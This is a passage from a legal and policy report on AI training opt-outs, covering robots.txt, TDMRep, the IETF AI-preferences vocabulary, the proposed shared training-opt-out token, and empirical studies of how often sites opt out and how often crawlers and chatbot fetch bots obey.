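| TDM·AI | Work, through a register | Mining and AI training | Single work | Can be found again from the content | Signed declaration | In development |

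### A reserved photograph on someone else's site

Suppose a photographer refuses mining of lake.jpg in robots.txt, in a TDMRep header and in the picture's Data Mining field. A travel blog then reposts the picture. The blog has no robots.txt file and has never used TDMRep.

An AI company's crawler visits the blog and requests robots.txt. The server replies that the file doesn't exist, so the crawler may fetch everything. The crawler finds no tdmrep.json and no TDMRep header, and downloads the picture. It has followed both protocols without visiting the site where the photographer refused.

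If the blog posted the original file, the company can still find the refusal in the Data Mining field, provided its software looks there. But many publishing systems make a smaller version of a picture and discard the metadata to save space. The company could then learn of the refusal only from a register, if the photographer had entered the picture and the company checked.

Metadata is usually missing, at least from news pictures. IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) examined 7,350 pictures from 477 publishers on 1 November 2026 and found any IPTC metadata in only 9.9% of them. It found none in the pictures from 377 of the publishers.

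These figures do not show how often publishers remove a photographer's metadata, because some pictures never had any. IPTC's *About Metawatch* says it is hard to tell from the published picture alone whether metadata was removed or never there. The survey takes one main picture per article, the one most likely to come from an agency with its metadata intact, so the share for all news pictures is probably lower still.

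In 2018, the image-tracking company IMATAG found that 80% of editorial pictures had no metadata. By September 2026 that share had risen to 89%, while the share with a credit or copyright notice had stayed at about 8%. Over roughly the same period, the share of pictures with credit information rose from zero to 95% at *USA Today* and fell from 31% to zero at the *Washington Post*. Publishers can evidently keep metadata if they set up their software to do so.

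It is unclear whether the photographer's refusal legally covers the copy on the blog. Article 4(3) refers to the use of works, which suggests that one refusal could protect the photograph everywhere. But the refusal must take an appropriate form. The German and Danish appeal courts require that software be able to recognise it, and a crawler on the blog would find no refusal there. Neither court had to decide the question, because the refusals in both cases were on the websites from which the defendants copied.

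The photographer could argue instead that an unauthorised copy is not lawfully accessible, so the exception never applied. The Advocate General would exclude obviously illegal sources, but a travel blog with one unauthorised picture does not seem obviously illegal. The argument is unavailable if the photographer licensed the picture to the site, because a newspaper with permission to publish it is a lawful source, even if the newspaper's own software deleted the refusal. Under the present rules, that photographer would have to negotiate a licence term requiring the newspaper to keep the metadata or make its own reservation.

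### When signals disagree

Each protocol has rules only for conflicts within itself, and these rules differ. If equivalent rules in robots.txt allow and disallow the same page, the crawler should treat it as allowed, but if an RSL licence both permits and prohibits the same use, the prohibition applies.

In TDMRep, the most specific notice usually takes precedence. A value in the HTTP header replaces one from tdmrep.json, and a value inside a web page, e-book or PDF replaces both. A publisher that reserves its whole site can therefore exempt one report by writing 0 into that report's file. But if the publishing software adds a 0 to every page by mistake, it cancels the reservation for all of them. In RSL, the more specific licence also takes precedence, but where the terms conflict, companies must honour the most restrictive combination.

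No protocol in the table can settle conflicts with all the others. Suppose the photographer's robots.txt allows every crawler, the TDMRep header is set to 1, and the picture's IPTC Data Mining field still contains "Allowed" from an earlier project. TDMRep has no rule about IPTC fields, and the "Allowed" value has no effect on the TDMRep header. *The Development of Generative Artificial Intelligence from a Copyright Perspective* (2025), a study for the EU Intellectual Property Office, lists such conflicts among the difficulties of putting reservations into practice.

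A company can resolve part of this by working out what each signal means. An "allow" rule in robots.txt permits fetching, which does not contradict the TDMRep header, because a rightholder may want the work to appear in search results but not be mined. The "Allowed" in the Data Mining field does contradict the header, and which of the two applies may depend on who wrote each notice and when. The safest policy is to leave the picture out, since the company loses only one picture if it is wrong, whereas wrongly including it may infringe copyright.

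That policy disadvantages rightholders who want their work mined. If every refusal prevails, a website's operator can block training on pictures that belong to photographers who would have allowed it. Signed declarations could help a company decide whose choice to follow, but only if the company can check that the signer holds the rights.

### EUIPO's verdict and the case for a register

Researchers in Turin compared the available reservation measures in a study for EUIPO. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), they used more than 17 criteria, including robustness, ease of use and whether a measure works offline. They found none ideal, mainly because none enforces itself. The study's executive briefing likewise describes the measures as "just informative".

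EUIPO calls robots.txt the de facto standard but a temporary solution. The file cannot distinguish well between uses, rightholders depend on website managers to write it, and it works only if scrapers identify themselves. Rightholders told the researchers they often combine legal notices with several technical ones. They wanted more standardisation, but also the freedom to use different measures in different situations.

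Combining measures is sensible while companies read different signals, and it partly makes up for the weaknesses of each measure. But there are then more ways for the notices to conflict, and a photographer has to maintain them in several formats without knowing which ones a company will check.

EUIPO suggests that public authorities could run federated databases of reservations, meaning separate databases that work together. A TDM·AI statement published by WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, similarly proposes linking each opt-out to the work's fingerprint and making it available in public registers. Creative Commons has also proposed an EU register, and the Commission is studying one.

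A fingerprint register is the best available way to handle reposted photographs, and it would also give a court or the AI Office a dated record of the refusal. Someone would have to check the entries, or a person with no rights in a picture could opt it out of mining or declare it free to use. If registration became the only valid way to opt out, that requirement could conflict with the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, which forbids making the exercise of copyright depend on formalities.

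A register would be less useful for governing AI systems in use. A chatbot can repeat the facts of a registered article from another site's rewritten version, which would have a different fingerprint. An AI agent's action on a website may involve no protected work to look up. A location-based signal is better suited to limiting what software does on a particular website, though it protects a photograph less well than a register does.

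## Negotiations over a shared vocabulary and signal

A website's notice can limit what software does with a page only if the site's operator and the software's developer mean the same thing by words such as "training" and "search". The IETF, the standards body behind the robots.txt specification, set up its AI Preferences group (AIPREF) in January 2025 to agree on such terms. The group aimed to finish in August 2025, then in August 2026, and missed both dates.

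### Two drafts and a narrow charter

The group's charter, published on the IETF page *AI Preferences (aipref)*, calls for a vocabulary of AI uses, a way to attach preferences to content, and a method for reconciling conflicting preferences. It excludes technical enforcement, checks on crawlers' identity, registers of preferences and audits of AI training. The format is therefore the only part of a binding signal that the group can supply.

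*A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (2026), edited by Paul Keller of Open Future and Martin Thomson of Mozilla, gives each use a short label, which a site sets to "y" or "n". If the site sets neither, its preference is "unknown", and each company decides how to treat that. If two statements about the same file conflict, the refusal normally prevails.

A second draft covers where to put the labels. Illyes and Thomson (2025), in *AI Preference Attachment*, place them in an HTTP header or in a new robots.txt line:

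```
User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

With these lines, an operator lets every crawler fetch every page but refuses training. A later version, IETF's *AI Preference Attachment* (2025), lets the operator put a path before the label, so a photographer could refuse training only for /photos/.

### How the first vocabulary failed

By July 2025 the vocabulary had five categories. Open Future's *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025) reproduces their wording. The widest, Automated Processing, repeated the EU directive's definition of text and data mining almost word for word. Keller had argued for a category of roughly that scope in June, on behalf of EU copyright holders, according to the IETF's *AIPREF Working Group Interim Meeting* (2025). Automated Processing contained the other four categories, which were Search, AI Training, a subcategory of AI Training for generative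 AI, and AI Use, which meant using a work "as input to a trained AI/ML model".

AI Use was the first term dropped. Publishers wanted it because it covered chatbots that answer from live pages, which they expected to be central to new business models. But it also covered software that captions a video for a deaf viewer. Opponents objected that the term would give publishers control over uses that copyright had never let them control. On 8 August the group's chairs, Mark Nottingham and Suresh Krishnan, told the editors to remove it because they found it "difficult to see a path to consensus".

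In September the chairs made a last call, the stage at which an IETF group asks whether a text is ready, but it failed. IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) describes one objection as particularly relevant: AI is a technique, not a purpose, so refusing it is like refusing the Python programming language. Search engines use AI throughout, and a site that refused it might disappear from their results.

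The objection is a good reason to change the wording, but it does not answer the publishers' complaint. A news site that refuses AI answers wants readers to visit for its reporting, and it would lose the same readers if people wrote the summaries instead. A refusal based on the result would express that aim better than one based on the technology.

The group tried this approach at a meeting in Zürich that autumn. The training categories were replaced with Foundation Model Production, meaning the training or fine-tuning of large general-purpose models. The AI Output category covered any use of a work in an AI system to produce output for the system's clients. The Search category covered results that linked to the source and showed only verbatim excerpts.

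These terms met objections in Montreal in November. IETF's *Session Summary* (2025), an AI-generated account of the meeting, describes the group as "back to square one". The definition of AI Output counted other programs as clients, and participants could not agree where a company's responsibility ended once its system passed text to another. Automated Processing drew the same objection about accessibility as AI Use. Its supporters replied that site operators cannot list uses that nobody has invented yet, and that policymakers would have another body define such a category if the IETF did not. The chairs expected to drop both terms. Their slides for the session, published by the IETF, called the chance of meeting the new August 2026 deadline "currently unforeseeable".

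By March 2026 the chairs were trying to finish a "Minimum Viable Product", according to minutes from the IETF (2026). The draft of 28 April contained only training and search. The group met in person again in late August, and AI Use returned in the September draft in a narrower form.

| Draft | Training | Live answers | Search | Catch-all category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Training any AI model, with generative AI as a subcategory | AI Use: any input to a trained model | Directing users to the source | Automated Processing |
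| October 2025 | Training or fine-tuning a foundation model | AI Output: producing output for a system's clients | Link and verbatim excerpts | Automated Processing |
| April 2026 | Producing or refining a model that can generate content | None | Link and excerpts, no summaries | None |
| September 2026 | Changing the learned parameters of a generative model | AI Use: input to a generative model, unless the user provides it directly | Link and excerpts, no summaries | None |

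The September draft still carries a notice that it does not reflect consensus. Neither the IETF's July nor November meeting appears to have produced an agreed vocabulary.

Without the catch-all category, European rightholders cannot use the vocabulary to fully reserve their rights under Article 4. The label "train-ai=n" applies only to the training of generative models, so a company could still mine the work for media monitoring. A rightholder who wants to refuse all mining needs another protocol, such as TDMRep.

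### What the remaining terms cover

In early November, Cooper reported that the group had made progress on defining training and had provisionally agreed on most of the definition of search, but discussion of AI use remained contentious.

Even the training definition has changed repeatedly. *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (IETF, 2026), from a meeting in Toronto, records a fear of "bait-and-switch", in which a company trains a model for another purpose and later uses it to generate content. Attendees polled at the meeting favoured a definition that covered AI models in general. But the September draft covers only generative models and excludes any model that performs only non-generative tasks, even if it can generate content. Whether a refusal applies therefore depends on how a company uses the model, and the draft does not settle what happens if that use changes after training.

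Under the search definition, an application must mainly "select assets and direct users to the location of those assets". It must link to the original, and any excerpts must help users judge whether a result is relevant. In Toronto, 75% of those polled voted to drop the word "verbatim", so that search engines could translate an excerpt or read it aloud.

A site that permits search also permits the processing behind it, including training models used only for search, even if the site otherwise refuses training. A photographer can therefore write "train-ai=n, search=y" and still appear in search results, but cannot check whether the search company uses those models for anything else.

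AI Use now means using a work as input to a generative model when the user has not directly provided it. The term covers a chatbot finding a news article by itself and answering from it, but not a chatbot answering from an article the user uploaded as a file. Keller and Thomson list a third case as unresolved, where the user pastes the article's web address into the chatbot. If pasting the address counts as directly providing the article, a site's refusal has no effect whenever a user supplies a link. If it does not, the site can refuse to let a chatbot explain a page that the user can open in a browser.

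### The effect of possible legal force on the talks

Publishers told the Toronto meeting that crawling sites to answer questions live was replacing search traffic, and that chatbots harmed their brands with garbled "Frankenstein recipes". Advocates for libraries and disabled people wanted to protect research, captioning and screen readers. Search companies said they train and use models to produce search results. EDRLab, which develops e-book software and took part in the talks, recalls that most participants were Americans with a web background and that they occasionally had to be reminded that other legal systems exist.

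Open Future reports that several participants resisted AI Use because lawmakers could require companies to obey preferences expressed in the vocabulary. They cited the EU Code of Practice as a precedent because it had done this with robots.txt. Open Future replied that the Code's provision covers only the training of general-purpose models. In Montreal, one participant nevertheless expected the European Commission to treat an IETF extension of robots.txt as binding.

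Open Future is right about the Code, but a future law could refer to the vocabulary more broadly, and no IETF text can prevent that. Legal force would make an opt-out from live answers worth having, but the possibility of legal force also made it harder to agree on a term for that opt-out.

The editors have tried to stay neutral on whether a preference binds anyone. In their April draft, Keller and Thomson wrote that preferences "do not themselves create rights, obligations, or prohibitions". The September draft omits that sentence. It says the specification does not ensure that companies follow preferences and does not address laws or contracts that might require them to. Its introduction still refers to possible use in countries where a preference creates legal obligations.

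In the EU, this neutrality should make little difference to training, because Article 4 gives reservations legal force and "train-ai=n" could serve as a valid reservation whatever the IETF intended. "ai-use=n" would have legal force only to the extent that copyright or another law restricts what the chatbot does.

One disputed passage in the September draft would extend a training preference beyond the company that trained the model. A company that distributes a model would have to pass on the preferences attached to the model's training data, or indicate which uses are consistent with them. Companies that deploy the model would then know of limits rightholders had set. The group has not decided whether to keep the passage.

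### One training refusal for every company

On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, submitted a separate draft to the IETF, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced their support the same day. Anyone can submit such a draft, and Cooper puts the number submitted at more than 1,000 a year. A draft has no formal standing unless a working group adopts it.

Kelley's proposal borrows the group's definition of training but expresses the refusal differently. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces the sample file:

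```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The first line names a use of the content where robots.txt normally names a crawler. The second refuses training on the whole site, and the third permits it for the press kit. One group applies to every participating company, so the operator no longer has to track the names of new crawlers.

The format also suits existing software, because Kelley adds a new name but no new kind of line. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, notes that Google's software discards robots.txt lines it does not recognise, which would include the Content-Usage line in the working group's draft.

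A crawler without its own group normally follows the group marked with an asterisk, but that group never applies to Kelley's token. If it did, operators who wrote "Disallow: /" under the asterisk years ago to keep out unknown crawlers would now be refusing training, and those who allowed everything would be consenting to it. No robots.txt file written before the proposal expresses a preference through the token, so every site that wants to refuse training has to add a group for it.

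The token does not block crawlers. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* quotes the draft, which describes the token as "not a directive for crawling behavior". As with Google-Extended, site operators therefore cannot tell from server logs whether a company has respected the refusal.

### How the companies' pledges differ

None of the four companies fully honoured the token when they announced their support, and they do not all interpret it the same way.

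| Company | What a refusal will cover | Live answers | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Everything Google-Extended covers, unless the site has a separate rule for that name | Also refused in Gemini's apps and on Vertex AI | Early 2027 |
| Microsoft | Training | Separate preference, allowed by default | 1 February 2027 |
| OpenAI | "Foundational generative AI training" | Not covered | "In the coming months" |
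| Anthropic | Training, as in Kelley's draft | Not covered | Work under way, no date given |

Google's interpretation goes furthest beyond training. A publisher that uses the token only to refuse training will also disappear from Gemini answers based on web pages. The publisher could add a separate rule allowing Google-Extended, but that name also covers training, so the rule may cancel the training refusal. According to Sasson, publishers can opt out of Google's AI-written search summaries separately in Search Console, Google's tool for website owners.

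Microsoft gives publishers separate controls over the use of their content for "training, grounding, or both", according to the company announcement quoted in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026). A publisher can keep individual pages out of live AI answers. It can also allow a page to be used in answers from Microsoft's own products, such as Copilot, but not in the services Microsoft sells to other businesses. None of these choices affects whether Bing lists the page.

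On 1 March 2027 Microsoft will stop treating two older tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as opt-outs from training or live answers. It will ignore them sooner on any site where it finds one of the new preferences. A publisher that converts only some of its pages could therefore unintentionally remove the old protection from the rest.

In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI calls the pledge voluntary and promises to keep its existing crawler controls. TechRadar points out that "foundational" training sounds narrower than the definition in the draft. If OpenAI means only the initial training of its large models, later fine-tuning might fall outside the pledge. Meta welcomed the signal but has not promised to follow it.

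In the EU, these pledges could matter more than the IETF's approval. Adoption by four of the largest AI developers would help a rightholder meet the Danish appeal court's test, which depends on what scraping software typically recognises. The Code of Practice does not yet require signatories to follow the token, because the current robots.txt specification does not cover it. That would change if the Commission added the token to its list of agreed protocols.

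### Publishers' objections

Alex Springer of SPUR, a publishers' coalition that works on standards, called the companies' joint announcement "the antithesis" of the standards process (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*). The companies endorsed a draft before the working group had discussed it. In the companies' defence, the group had missed two deadlines, and it can still adopt, change or reject the proposal. But if many sites add the token before the group decides, the group will find it hard to persuade them to switch.

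Springer also objects that the proposal treats training as permitted unless a publisher refuses. Formally, a site without the token has expressed no preference, but in practice Springer is right wherever the law allows training without consent, as EU law normally does unless the rightsholder has reserved its rights. That default comes from the law, so a different signal would not change it.

Paul Bannister of Raptive, which represents online publishers, called the token "window dressing". The companies have not promised to avoid buying material from other firms' scrapers or using Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so a company could respect the token in its own crawling and still train on a copy of the same page from elsewhere. Bannister still sees some use in the token as one more control among many.

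Cooper criticises the proposal for omitting a matching token for search, which would have let sites easily accept search and refuse training. Google and Microsoft, which account for almost all web search, could have backed one. Cooper also faults the proposal for lacking a shared signal for live answers, even though the industry's attention has moved from training to that use.

### Why live answers proved harder

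Training was easier to agree on partly because a company can tell whether it has used a page to train a model. Live retrieval is harder to delimit because the same software may fetch a page to answer a question, translate the text or read it aloud, and publishers object to only some of these uses. Commercial interests probably matter too, since publishers who refuse to let their pages be used in live answers can deprive an existing product of fresh information almost immediately.

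The use can be defined. Microsoft has a working category for live answers in its own products, and Cloudflare's ai-input signal covers much the same use. But Microsoft can decide borderline cases for itself and change those decisions later. A shared term would have to work for every company's software, and once it had legal force, each borderline case could become a lawsuit. A legislator who wanted to protect opt-outs from live answers would therefore probably have to decide those cases in the law itself, including what happens when a user pastes in a link or relies on an AI screen reader.

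## Measurements of how far opt-outs are used and obeyed

The IETF's vocabulary is unfinished, so anyone who wants to refuse AI training has to use existing signals. Most websites use none. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.45 million working websites under the national domains of Germany, Poland, Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic in October 2026. The share that refused AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic.

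The true shares are probably somewhat higher, because Lawenda took the lists of sites from the Common Crawl archive, whose crawler skips sites that refuse it. To measure the gap, Lawenda also drew 10,000 domains at random from Slovakia's official register. Of those that responded, 4.30% refused training, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list. Neither figure includes sites that block AI crawlers on their servers without publishing a notice.

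### Popular sites refuse more often

Sites in a worldwide popularity ranking refused 3.6 to 13 times as often as unranked sites, depending on the country. Refusals are even more common among news publishers. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) reports that about 75% of the top publishers blocked AI crawlers, starting at different times from mid-2023. According to Lawenda, *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. A developer that respects refusals may therefore collect less reliable reporting and a larger share of misinformation.

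Most site operators do not name AI crawlers in robots.txt. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 64.1% of the robots.txt files in its sample contained only rules for all crawlers. Operators who do name an AI crawler usually ban it from the whole site. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined the sites that hosted the images in a training dataset. For each AI crawler, more than 80% of the images whose sites named it came from sites that banned it completely.

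A count of sites also understates how much text the opt-outs cover, because large sites opt out more often. *Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 audit of major training collections summarised in *terms.txt* (2026), found that in April 2023 hardly any of the text came from sites that restricted AI crawlers in robots.txt. A year later the share was above 5% overall and above a quarter for the best-maintained sites.

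Of the 40,455 popular sites that *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) tracks, 484 lifted their restrictions on GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, between August 2023 and October 2024. Many belonged to publishers that had licensed their content to OpenAI. For these publishers, the opt-out seems to have worked as the Advocate General expects, by letting them license content they had withheld.

### Platforms often make the choice

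The high Czech and Slovak figures come mostly from Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops and writes its customers' robots.txt files. Its default setting allows search, disallows training and leaves live answers open. Lawenda calculates that without Shoptet's template, the Czech share would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%. Archived copies of the files suggest that the training opt-out was added only in August or September 2026.

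Site owners rarely opt out of AI training themselves. At most 2.1% of sites carry a refusal on platforms where owners have to choose it, compared with 60% to 95% on platforms that refuse training by default.

That low figure does not mean that owners agree to training. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* surveyed 203 artists and found that more than 97% wanted a way to keep crawlers out, but 59% had never heard of robots.txt. It also examined 1,182 artists' websites and found that most were on platforms that do not let customers edit the file. Squarespace offers a simple switch to block crawlers, and 17% of the artists on Squarespace had turned it on.

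A reservation must be express, so a default that a shop owner has never seen may not be valid. Lawenda treats the question as legally open. Shoptet only hosts shops and does not market their pictures, unlike the agency in the LAION case, which could make a reservation for its photographer. But an AI company cannot tell from a robots.txt file who chose the setting, so its only safe course is to treat the reservation as valid.

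### Refusals that robots.txt does not show

A site can refuse AI companies in its terms of use while its robots.txt file allows every crawler, as BoligPortal did in Denmark. *terms.txt* reports that the 2024 audit often found such contradictions. In C4, one of the collections it examined, 45% of the text came from sites whose terms restricted crawling.

The problem is much rarer on ordinary sites, at least for express refusals of mining or AI training. Lawenda sampled the terms of 8,000 sites in each of the five countries and estimated that between 0.005% and 0.092% of all sites refuse in their terms. In Germany, counting refusals that appear only in the terms would raise the number of opt-outs by about 5%. These estimates are much lower than the audit's, partly because the audit weighted sites by how much text they supplied and counted restrictions on crawling more generally. Lawenda looked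 for opt-outs from mining or AI training, so a general ban on bots like the one in the LAION case would probably not count.

Mismatches between server blocks and robots.txt are far more common. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* tested the 10,000 most popular sites in October 2024 by requesting pages first as an ordinary browser and then under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. At least 14% of the sites blocked the crawlers, but only 35 of those 1,433 sites also disallowed them by name in robots.txt. A block leaves no statement that another company could read if it obtained the same page from an archive, so publishers that rely on blocking alone may have made no valid reservation.

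### Training crawlers mostly obey

Researchers can test whether crawlers obey an opt-out by publishing one on a website and checking the server's log, which records every request and the name the visitor gave. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* describes two test sites that refused AI crawlers between September 2024 and March 2025. Nine AI crawlers visited unprompted, and seven obeyed the refusal.

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tested many more bots by changing the rules on a busy university website in early 2025. They first asked bots to wait 30 seconds between requests, then limited most of them to one folder, and finally banned most of them from the whole site. Average compliance was 62% with the delay, 31% with the folder rule and 26% with the site-wide ban. They conclude that bots are less likely to obey stricter rules.

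AI training crawlers showed a different pattern, with compliance of 56% for the delay, 35% for the folder rule and 77% for the total ban. The overall averages include many bots unrelated to AI, and a bot that was already slow counted as complying with the delay without changing anything. The three percentages also measure different things. Under the total ban, for example, compliance is the share of a bot's requests that went to robots.txt, the only file it was still allowed to fetch.

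| Crawler | Main use | Response to a ban in *Somesite I Used To Crawl* | Compliance with the total ban in Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Training | Obeyed | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Training | Obeyed | 100% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | Training | Read the file and ignored it | 3% |
| Amazonbot | AI search | Obeyed | 100% |
| Applebot | AI search | Obeyed | 4% |
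| PerplexityBot | AI search | Did not visit | 20% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | Fetching pages for users | Obeyed when triggered; one unexplained visit without reading the file | 100% |

The two results for Applebot are hard to reconcile. Other bots using its name may explain the difference, since anyone can write "Applebot" in a request. Kim and colleagues attribute some of the disobedience they recorded to such impostors.

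A company can also hide disobedience by sending a second crawler that presents itself as an ordinary browser, so that the requests are not logged under its official crawler's name. Headless browsers, which run without a screen and often serve as anonymous scrapers, complied with the total ban only 1% of the time. The good results for GPTBot and ClaudeBot therefore show that these crawlers obey under their own names, but do not rule out that their operators obtain refused pages in another way.

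### Bots that fetch pages for users

AI systems obey opt-outs much less often when they fetch pages live to answer users' questions. Cloudflare, which sells protection against bots, says that page requests of this kind grew more than 15-fold on its network during 2025.

Between September and November 2026, Chen, Canini and colleagues asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI about pages on two websites the researchers controlled (*Fetch, Read, Reuse*, 2026). Anthropic's bot, Claude-User, made 99.9% of its page requests within an hour of reading robots.txt. OpenAI's ChatGPT-User never requested the file and, as far as the researchers could tell, neither did xAI's bot.

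The test sites allowed every crawler, so none of the three companies broke a ban. A bot that never requests robots.txt can obey it only if its operator gets the rules some other way. OpenAI's documentation says that "robots.txt rules may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a person starts each visit, while Anthropic makes no such exception for visits started by a person.

OpenAI's practice appears to have changed. ChatGPT-User obeyed robots.txt when researchers triggered it in November 2024, and it complied fully with the university's total ban in early 2025. The tests differed, since the 2024 test used ChatGPT itself and the 2026 test used OpenAI's API. Even so, a publisher that relied on the earlier behaviour may no longer have a working opt-out.

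A publisher can still block ChatGPT-User on its server, because the bot's requests include its name. xAI's bot is much harder to block, because its requests identify it as a browser on a Mac and came from 7,774 addresses on about 1,260 networks. Even if the Court of Justice makes it unlawful to get round an effective block, a publisher would first need a block that can recognise the bot.

Smaller services obey robots.txt less reliably than the large companies' own assistants. The 2024 tests covered 23 third-party services that fetch pages for apps built on ChatGPT. Twenty never requested robots.txt, and only one reliably obeyed it.

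### Pages that stay in answers after a refusal

A chatbot may keep using a page even if no bot visits it again. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 20 websites about invented people and companies, and served different details to each visiting bot. For example, they might serve Google's crawler a page with New York as Alice's hometown, and serve another bot a page with Los Angeles. If New York later appeared in a chatbot's answer, the researchers knew the chatbot had used the copy served to Google's crawler.

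Of the 18 chatbots that gave usable answers, ten repeated details that only the crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave had received. Claude, for instance, repeated details served to Brave's crawler. A publisher that refuses only an AI company's own bots may therefore still appear in answers from the company's chatbot through a search engine, and may have to leave that search engine to prevent this.

After two months the researchers took ten of the sites offline and banned all crawlers from the other ten. Over the next two weeks, 12 of the 18 chatbots still repeated content from both groups. The researchers credit only Duck.ai with respecting both signals.

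These results do not prove that anyone ignored a ban, because search engines and chatbots had already collected the pages before the ban. The researchers never tested a site that had refused crawlers from its first day.

Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI store copies of pages too. All three reused a page fetched for one user to answer another, and their answers could lag behind changes to a page by 30 minutes to a day or more. Blocking a page through robots.txt or at the server therefore doesn't remove it from answers immediately.

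### What a model loses

Excluding sites that refuse AI crawlers from training data seems to have little effect on a general-purpose model's performance. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) trained two small language models in the same way, one on a large collection of educational web pages and the other on the same collection without sites that refused AI crawlers as of January 2025. The filter removed 8% of the text. The model trained on the filtered text averaged 42.8% on ten general tests and the other model 42.5%, a negligible difference.

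The researchers then removed 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had opted out, and the average barely changed. They suggest this is because other sites repeat much of what newspapers report.

Filtering reduced specialised knowledge more. Adding opted-out medical pages late in a filtered model's training raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and its score on a test of claims about health and science from 44.5% to 46.9%. Filtered models also did worse with facts from tables and with statements designed to mislead them.

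The experiment used models with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), far fewer than leading models have. Larger models retain more from individual sources, so they might lose more when those sources are removed. Opt-outs may also have become more common since January 2025, and the tests did not cover pictures or music.

Some developers already apply opt-out filters to the training data of full-scale models. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano et al., 2025) describes a Swiss model whose developers also removed pages collected before the site opted out. *Bielik 11B v3* (2026) reports a similar policy for a Polish model, covering robots.txt, opt-outs in page metadata and terms of service. These are the developers' own accounts, but they suggest that a company can check for several kinds of opt-out at once.

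Developers would lose far more data if they had to find positive evidence for each source. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), excluding sites known to have refused removes about 2% of one large collection of images and text, while keeping only sites whose robots.txt the team had on record would remove about 96%. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports a loss of 1.2 percentage points in accuracy after fine-tuning on openly licensed articles alone, but that training set was about half the size of the full one, which may explain the loss.

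Obeying opt-outs does little harm to the performance of general-purpose models, which makes it harder for AI companies to argue that opt-outs hold those models back. This also weakens the position of many rightholders who hope to sell licences, because a company has little reason to pay for a site it can leave out with almost no loss. Medical publishers are in a better position. So are news publishers in live retrieval, since none of these tests measured whether a chatbot could report yesterday's events.

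Blocking AI crawlers may also harm publishers. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* compares publishers that blocked these crawlers with others that had not yet done so or never did. Total traffic fell after blocking, as expected if some of it came from bots. The estimate for human visitors is also negative but too imprecise to show that blocking drives readers away.

### What an outsider can prove

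If a newspaper believes that a company trained a model on its articles despite an opt-out, the newspaper has to show what the opt-out said on the day of copying, that the company copied the articles, and that it did so for training.

The easiest part of proving that an AI company ignored an opt-out is showing that the site had refused its crawler, because public archives keep old robots.txt files. Fan and colleagues used the Internet Archive to find the month in which large sites first refused particular crawlers. A newspaper can use its server log to show that the company's crawler fetched an article, if the crawler used its real name. But the log can't show whether the company then used the article for training, search or something else. It also has no record of the company if the copy came from Common Crawl, a data seller or another website.

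Other websites often carry copies of a publisher's text. In the unfiltered collection, 0.354% of documents shared a 50-word passage with pages from *The New York Times*. Removing the sites that refused crawlers lowered the share only to 0.267%, largely because other sites had republished the newspaper's text.

The model's own output is sometimes better evidence. If a chatbot reproduces a long and distinctive passage, as ChatGPT did with the song lyrics in GEMA v OpenAI, its developer can hardly deny having trained on the text. But the output does not show which website the text came from, or whether that site had opted out. Models also do not recognisably reproduce many of the works they were trained on, so a failure to reproduce an article does not prove that it was left out of the training data.

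Membership inference is a statistical attempt to fill this gap. The tester checks whether a model finds a text more predictable than similar texts that it cannot have seen in training. The result is only reliable if the texts are well matched. Even then, an article may be predictable because it repeats familiar facts or because the model learned from a republished copy. Testers may also need the model's internal probabilities, which commercial developers don't have to provide.

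Fan and colleagues unintentionally showed how small the difference can be between a model trained with the refused pages and one trained without them. They tested how often each model could pick the real continuation of a *New York Times* article from its beginning. The model trained with the refused pages was right 50.6% of the time, and the one trained without them 48.6%. Nobody could confidently tell from such a score whether a developer had used the newspaper's own pages. Tests of this kind might help persuade a judge to order disclosure, but they are unlikely to prove infringement by themselves.

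Planted details give much stronger evidence when a chatbot retrieves pages live. Seiden and colleagues chose each detail from at least 1,000 possibilities, so the probability of two chance matches is about one in a million. BoligPortal caught ReData the same way. The method is less dependable for detecting training, because the publisher has to plant the details before the company copies the page, and the model has to memorize them well enough to repeat them. Even if the model does not repeat them, the company may have trained it on the page.

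Developers could settle many of these disputes by letting outsiders inspect their records. The *Apertus* team publishes its final decisions on datasets, and *Apertus 1.5* acknowledges that the team cannot check site-level opt-outs for images when a dataset records only an image-hosting address. Most disclosure is less useful; for example, *What Carries Forward?* (2026) describes a transparency index that gives developers a point for naming their crawler and explaining how it treats opt-outs, but outsiders cannot check that explanation without seeing the training data. When that data is undisclosed, rightholders still depend on a court order or on the AI Office's power to demand documents.

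## What happened to privacy signals with and without a law behind them

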